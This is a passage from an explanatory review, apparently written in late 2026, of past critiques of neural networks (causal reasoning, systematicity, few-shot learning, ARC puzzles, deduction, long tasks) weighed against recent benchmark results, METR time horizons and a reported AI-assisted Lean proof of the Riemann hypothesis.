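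### Pearl's view in 2026

Pearl has kept the main conclusion. In January he told the podcaster Sam Harris that scaling up cannot overcome certain mathematical limits, according to a transcript of Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026). He said that language models summarise "world models" that people have written down, rather than discovering them from data. In medicine, for example, he said they learn from doctors' interpretations of hospital data instead of the data themselves.

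In an interview from the summer, described in 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), Pearl says he wants to combine language models with causal models, and thinks that machines may have to explore their surroundings as babies do. Storing knowledge by cause has the advantage of keeping changes local. If a new car has one part in a different place, a diagnostic system built on causes needs a correction only there, while the same change can upset many correlations at once.

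In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu argue that GPT-4 disproved Pearl's criticism of AI. They still consider his theory valuable and think it is a good idea to equip machines with a separate engine for causal inference.

A language model that can write and run programs already comes close to this combination. Given the hospital records above, it can use what it has read about medicine to suggest that severity affects both treatment and recovery, and then write a few lines of code to correct for severity. The causal assumption comes from people, as Pearl says, but a human statistician would normally get it from the same sources. If nobody had studied the drug, neither could look the assumption up, and someone would have to run a trial.

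## What critics said networks could not do, and what happened

Critics have said that neural networks lack several abilities, including causal reasoning. Some predictions about the other abilities came with a test or led someone to build one, so we can check those predictions.

### Recombining known parts

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of thought systematicity and used it to argue against neural networks. A program that handles sentences as structures of symbols has this property automatically, because its rule for "loves" accepts any two names, but a network could just as easily learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain human thought or are just another way to build a machine that processes symbols.

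Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned this into a test, SCAN, in 2018. A network has to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. After training on a random 80% of about 20,000 commands, networks got nearly all the others right. They then trained networks on many combined commands for the other verbs, but on "jump" only by itself. The best network got about 1% of the combined "jump" commands right.

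Five years later they remedied this by training a transformer on many small invented languages, each with new word meanings and a few example translations. Memorising meanings was useless, so the network had to learn to recombine whatever the examples contained. It then did about as well as people on a similar puzzle and got under 1% of the "jump" commands wrong. It still failed completely when the answer had to be longer than any in its training data. Denny Zhou and colleagues had already got around that limit in 2022 by prompting a language model to split each command into parts and translate them in order. With 14 worked examples, the model got 99.7% right.

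Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that networks do not recombine parts automatically, but networks can learn to do so through training. They could reply that a network trained this way has become a symbol processor, which may be true but does not prevent us from building one.

The skill is still uneven. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of one private puzzle game with common mechanics before making its first move. But it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

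### Learning from a few examples

In 2017 Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that people can learn from few examples because they already know a lot about objects, causes and other minds, and build new concepts from old ones. Their best-known comparison used Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to collect blocks for an igloo. DeepMind's network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player, although it had trained for 924 hours and the player had practised for about two.

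By 2021 a system called EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, did better than people on a typical Atari game after two hours of practice. It was still far behind them on Frostbite itself.

In 2020 OpenAI showed that GPT-3, a language model, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The prediction has therefore failed for large networks that have already learned a great deal before they are given a new task, but it still mostly holds for networks that start with random weights.

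### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because with enough training data a developer can give a system almost any skill. He preferred to measure how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for, and designed the ARC puzzles to do this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and apply the same change to a new grid.

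GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5%. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and in December 2024 it solved 76%. Chollet and colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the best models at first scored in the low single digits. The Decoder reports that by July 2026 Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first set and 90.4% on the second.

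The third version consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions with that of the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

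A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. People solved all 135 games. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | With its maker's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
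| Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called a score of 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and guessed that models would master the test by the end of the year. That happened on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Even the lower score is better than it looks, because the formula squares the ratio of human to model actions. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human standard would get about 63%.

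Part of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on the private puzzle games. But neither Opus 5 nor OpenAI's Astra could have been trained on the hidden games themselves.

Chollet was right that making language models bigger would not be enough, since GPT-4o took a vastly larger investment than GPT-3 and barely did better on the puzzles. The same kind of network solved them with reinforcement learning and more thinking time. Astra's result also meets much of Chollet's standard, at least for games, because the test measures how efficiently a model learns something new.

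### Deduction with general statements

In 2001 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that networks of the usual kind could not learn rules such as "for every x, the answer is x" unless someone built in a way to represent variables. He gave the example of a network trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. A person who then sees 1111 copies it correctly, but the network outputs 1110, because its unit for the last digit has only learned to output 0. Constantin's doubts about concepts were closely related.

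Mathematics is the hardest test of this, because a theorem usually covers infinitely many cases. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. In the form that the proof checker Lean uses, the hypothesis runs roughly as follows: for every complex number s other than 1, if ζ(s) = 0 and there is no natural number n for which s = −2(n + 1), then the real part of s is ½. It contains both "for every" and "there is". Mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros by computer without finding an exception, which no more proves the hypothesis than seeing many even numbers proves that all numbers are even.

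On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one of Claude's ideas was to set the length of a chain of steps called theta lifts to the square root of a quantity X. Alpöge also admitted that he did not fully understand some of the mathematics.

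The Lean community certified the proof the next day. It had to rule out that the code proved some other statement, that Lean had a bug, or that the files contained a trick. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces the community's account of how it did so. Volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. They then ran several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, on an exported copy that could not execute anything. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

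Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, Zvi reports in *AI #196*. In late November the mathematician Daniel Litt still said that no human understood it, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Mathematicians usually understand first and prove afterwards, so this is an awkward case for the understanding argument. Alpöge contributed a great deal of knowledge, but the proof was finished before anyone could explain it.

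Whatever one thinks of networks on their own, the prediction that systems built on them would not master general statements has failed.

### Long tasks

Yann LeCun, who did much to develop convolutional networks, has argued that language models cannot stay on track for long. If a model makes an unrecoverable mistake at each step with probability e, then

P(no mistake in n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it gets through 100 steps without one 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the model never corrects its mistakes.

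METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the time the experts needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

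*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year.

#### How much the horizons mean

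The exact figures are uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

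In May, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main problem with these models is reliability. We can estimate the effect with LeCun's formula. If mistakes came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 9 hours, 95% on tasks of up to 2 hours, and 99% on tasks of up to 23 minutes.

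The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, nobody else is involved, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. OpenAI has published figures for the research work of its own staff, which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarises:

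| Time a person would need | Completed by AI alone, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures imply a horizon of just over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and forecasts based on METR's chart is growing.

But the same figures count against LeCun's argument. If mistakes simply accumulated, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46% would fall to 21%. It fell only to 35%, as we would expect if the agents repair some of their mistakes. This evidence is only suggestive, because people may hand over different kinds of work when a job is long.

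Models are weakest where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rated the designs of recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

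### What the critics think is still missing

Ilya Sutskever, who helped design AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He expected further scaling to bring improvements but thought something important would still be missing, because models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, and said that a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

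The 2026 evidence on this is mixed. The disappointing game with unfamiliar rules, and the gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's real ones, are what we would expect from Sutskever's comparison. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain as a result of narrow practice.

Sutton's objection is about goals. A language model learns what a person would probably write next, but gets no feedback from the world on whether that was the right thing to do. An animal learns when what happens differs from what it expected. Sutton therefore wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions. Reinforcement learning already lets language models do some of this, but it normally stops before the model goes into use.

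LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. They predict a summary rather than every pixel, leaving out details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A planner can use these predictions to compare possible actions. LeCun regards language models as useful but a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

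Marcus wants hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. He thinks such systems already exist and that much of the recent progress comes from them.

Many researchers share these doubts, or did recently. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to general intelligence. The survey came before nearly all the results above. Its question was also ambiguous, because respondents could disagree about whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning and tools.

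#### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at the job for years, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Training it further on new material can make it lose some of what it learned earlier, an effect McCloskey and Cohen found in neural networks in 1989. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills without this loss.

For now, developers mostly get around the problem by letting a model keep a record of its work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older parts when they became too long, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to everyone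 and were not made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

A model can therefore learn a great deal within one session without changing its weights. It loses what it learned when the session ends unless someone saves the notes, and it is unclear whether notes can replace the skill people acquire through months of practice. The critics are right that this problem is unsolved, but it limits current systems less than they expected.

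#### Data compared with a child

Chinchilla's training text contains about ten thousand times as much language as a child hears. A person reading day and night would need about 8,000 years to finish it.

LeCun replies that children get most of their data through their eyes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he puts the flow from the eyes to the brain at about 2 megabytes per second:

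16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

The text used to train a large language model comes to about the same amount of data: 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each. On this view, children don't learn from so little data after all, and language models are trained on the wrong kind. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason well, so the visual data can't be essential. Much of it is also repetitive.

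Astra learned new games in fewer actions than most people, but only after an enormous amount of training. The comparison is difficult because adults also bring decades of experience to a new game. The best models can learn efficiently once trained, but their training is still extremely inefficient by human standards.

#### Physical skill

In the 1980s Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This still describes the field fairly well, although robots are improving quickly. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes.

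Running repeats one movement thousands of times. Housework is much more varied, and it is where LeCun and Sutton's case is strongest. In a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning system scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished work. Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from, because nobody has recorded billions of hours of what hands feel and do. A robot in a real kitchen also can't attempt the same task a million times, as a program can with a mathematical problem.

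### Who gets the credit

The systems that overturned these predictions combine a network with other tools. They write and run code, search through many attempts, keep notes and use proof checkers. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to such tools and says it vindicates hybrid AI. The combination also resembles the mind Minsky expected, made of many cooperating parts. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis can reply that these systems owe nearly all their ability to the network.

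We can partly settle this by looking at what networks and proof checkers can each do alone. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. So networks can carry out difficult deductions unaided. The proof checker Lean has existed since the early 2010s, but a checker does not propose the ideas of a proof. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, describes AI models as statistical and Lean as "hyper-literal". The Riemann proof needed both, since no person could have checked 17 million lines.

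Checkers also help train the networks, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where this is possible. Marcus is right that something other than size was responsible for this progress, which counts against the strong scaling hypothesis that making the network larger is enough.

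The evidence gives less support to the idea that people must design the symbolic part of a mind. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC game with a harness people had written specially for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar game. Astra did far better with general-purpose settings. According to ARC Prize, it described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Symbols were useful, as Marcus had expected, but the network produced them itself.

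Minsky imagined many specialised parts, each with its own way of representing the world. In current systems, one very large network does most of what those parts would have done and uses a few simple, general tools. This is closer to a mathematician using a computer than to what Minsky imagined, though the network may well contain specialised parts that nobody designed and researchers have not yet identified.
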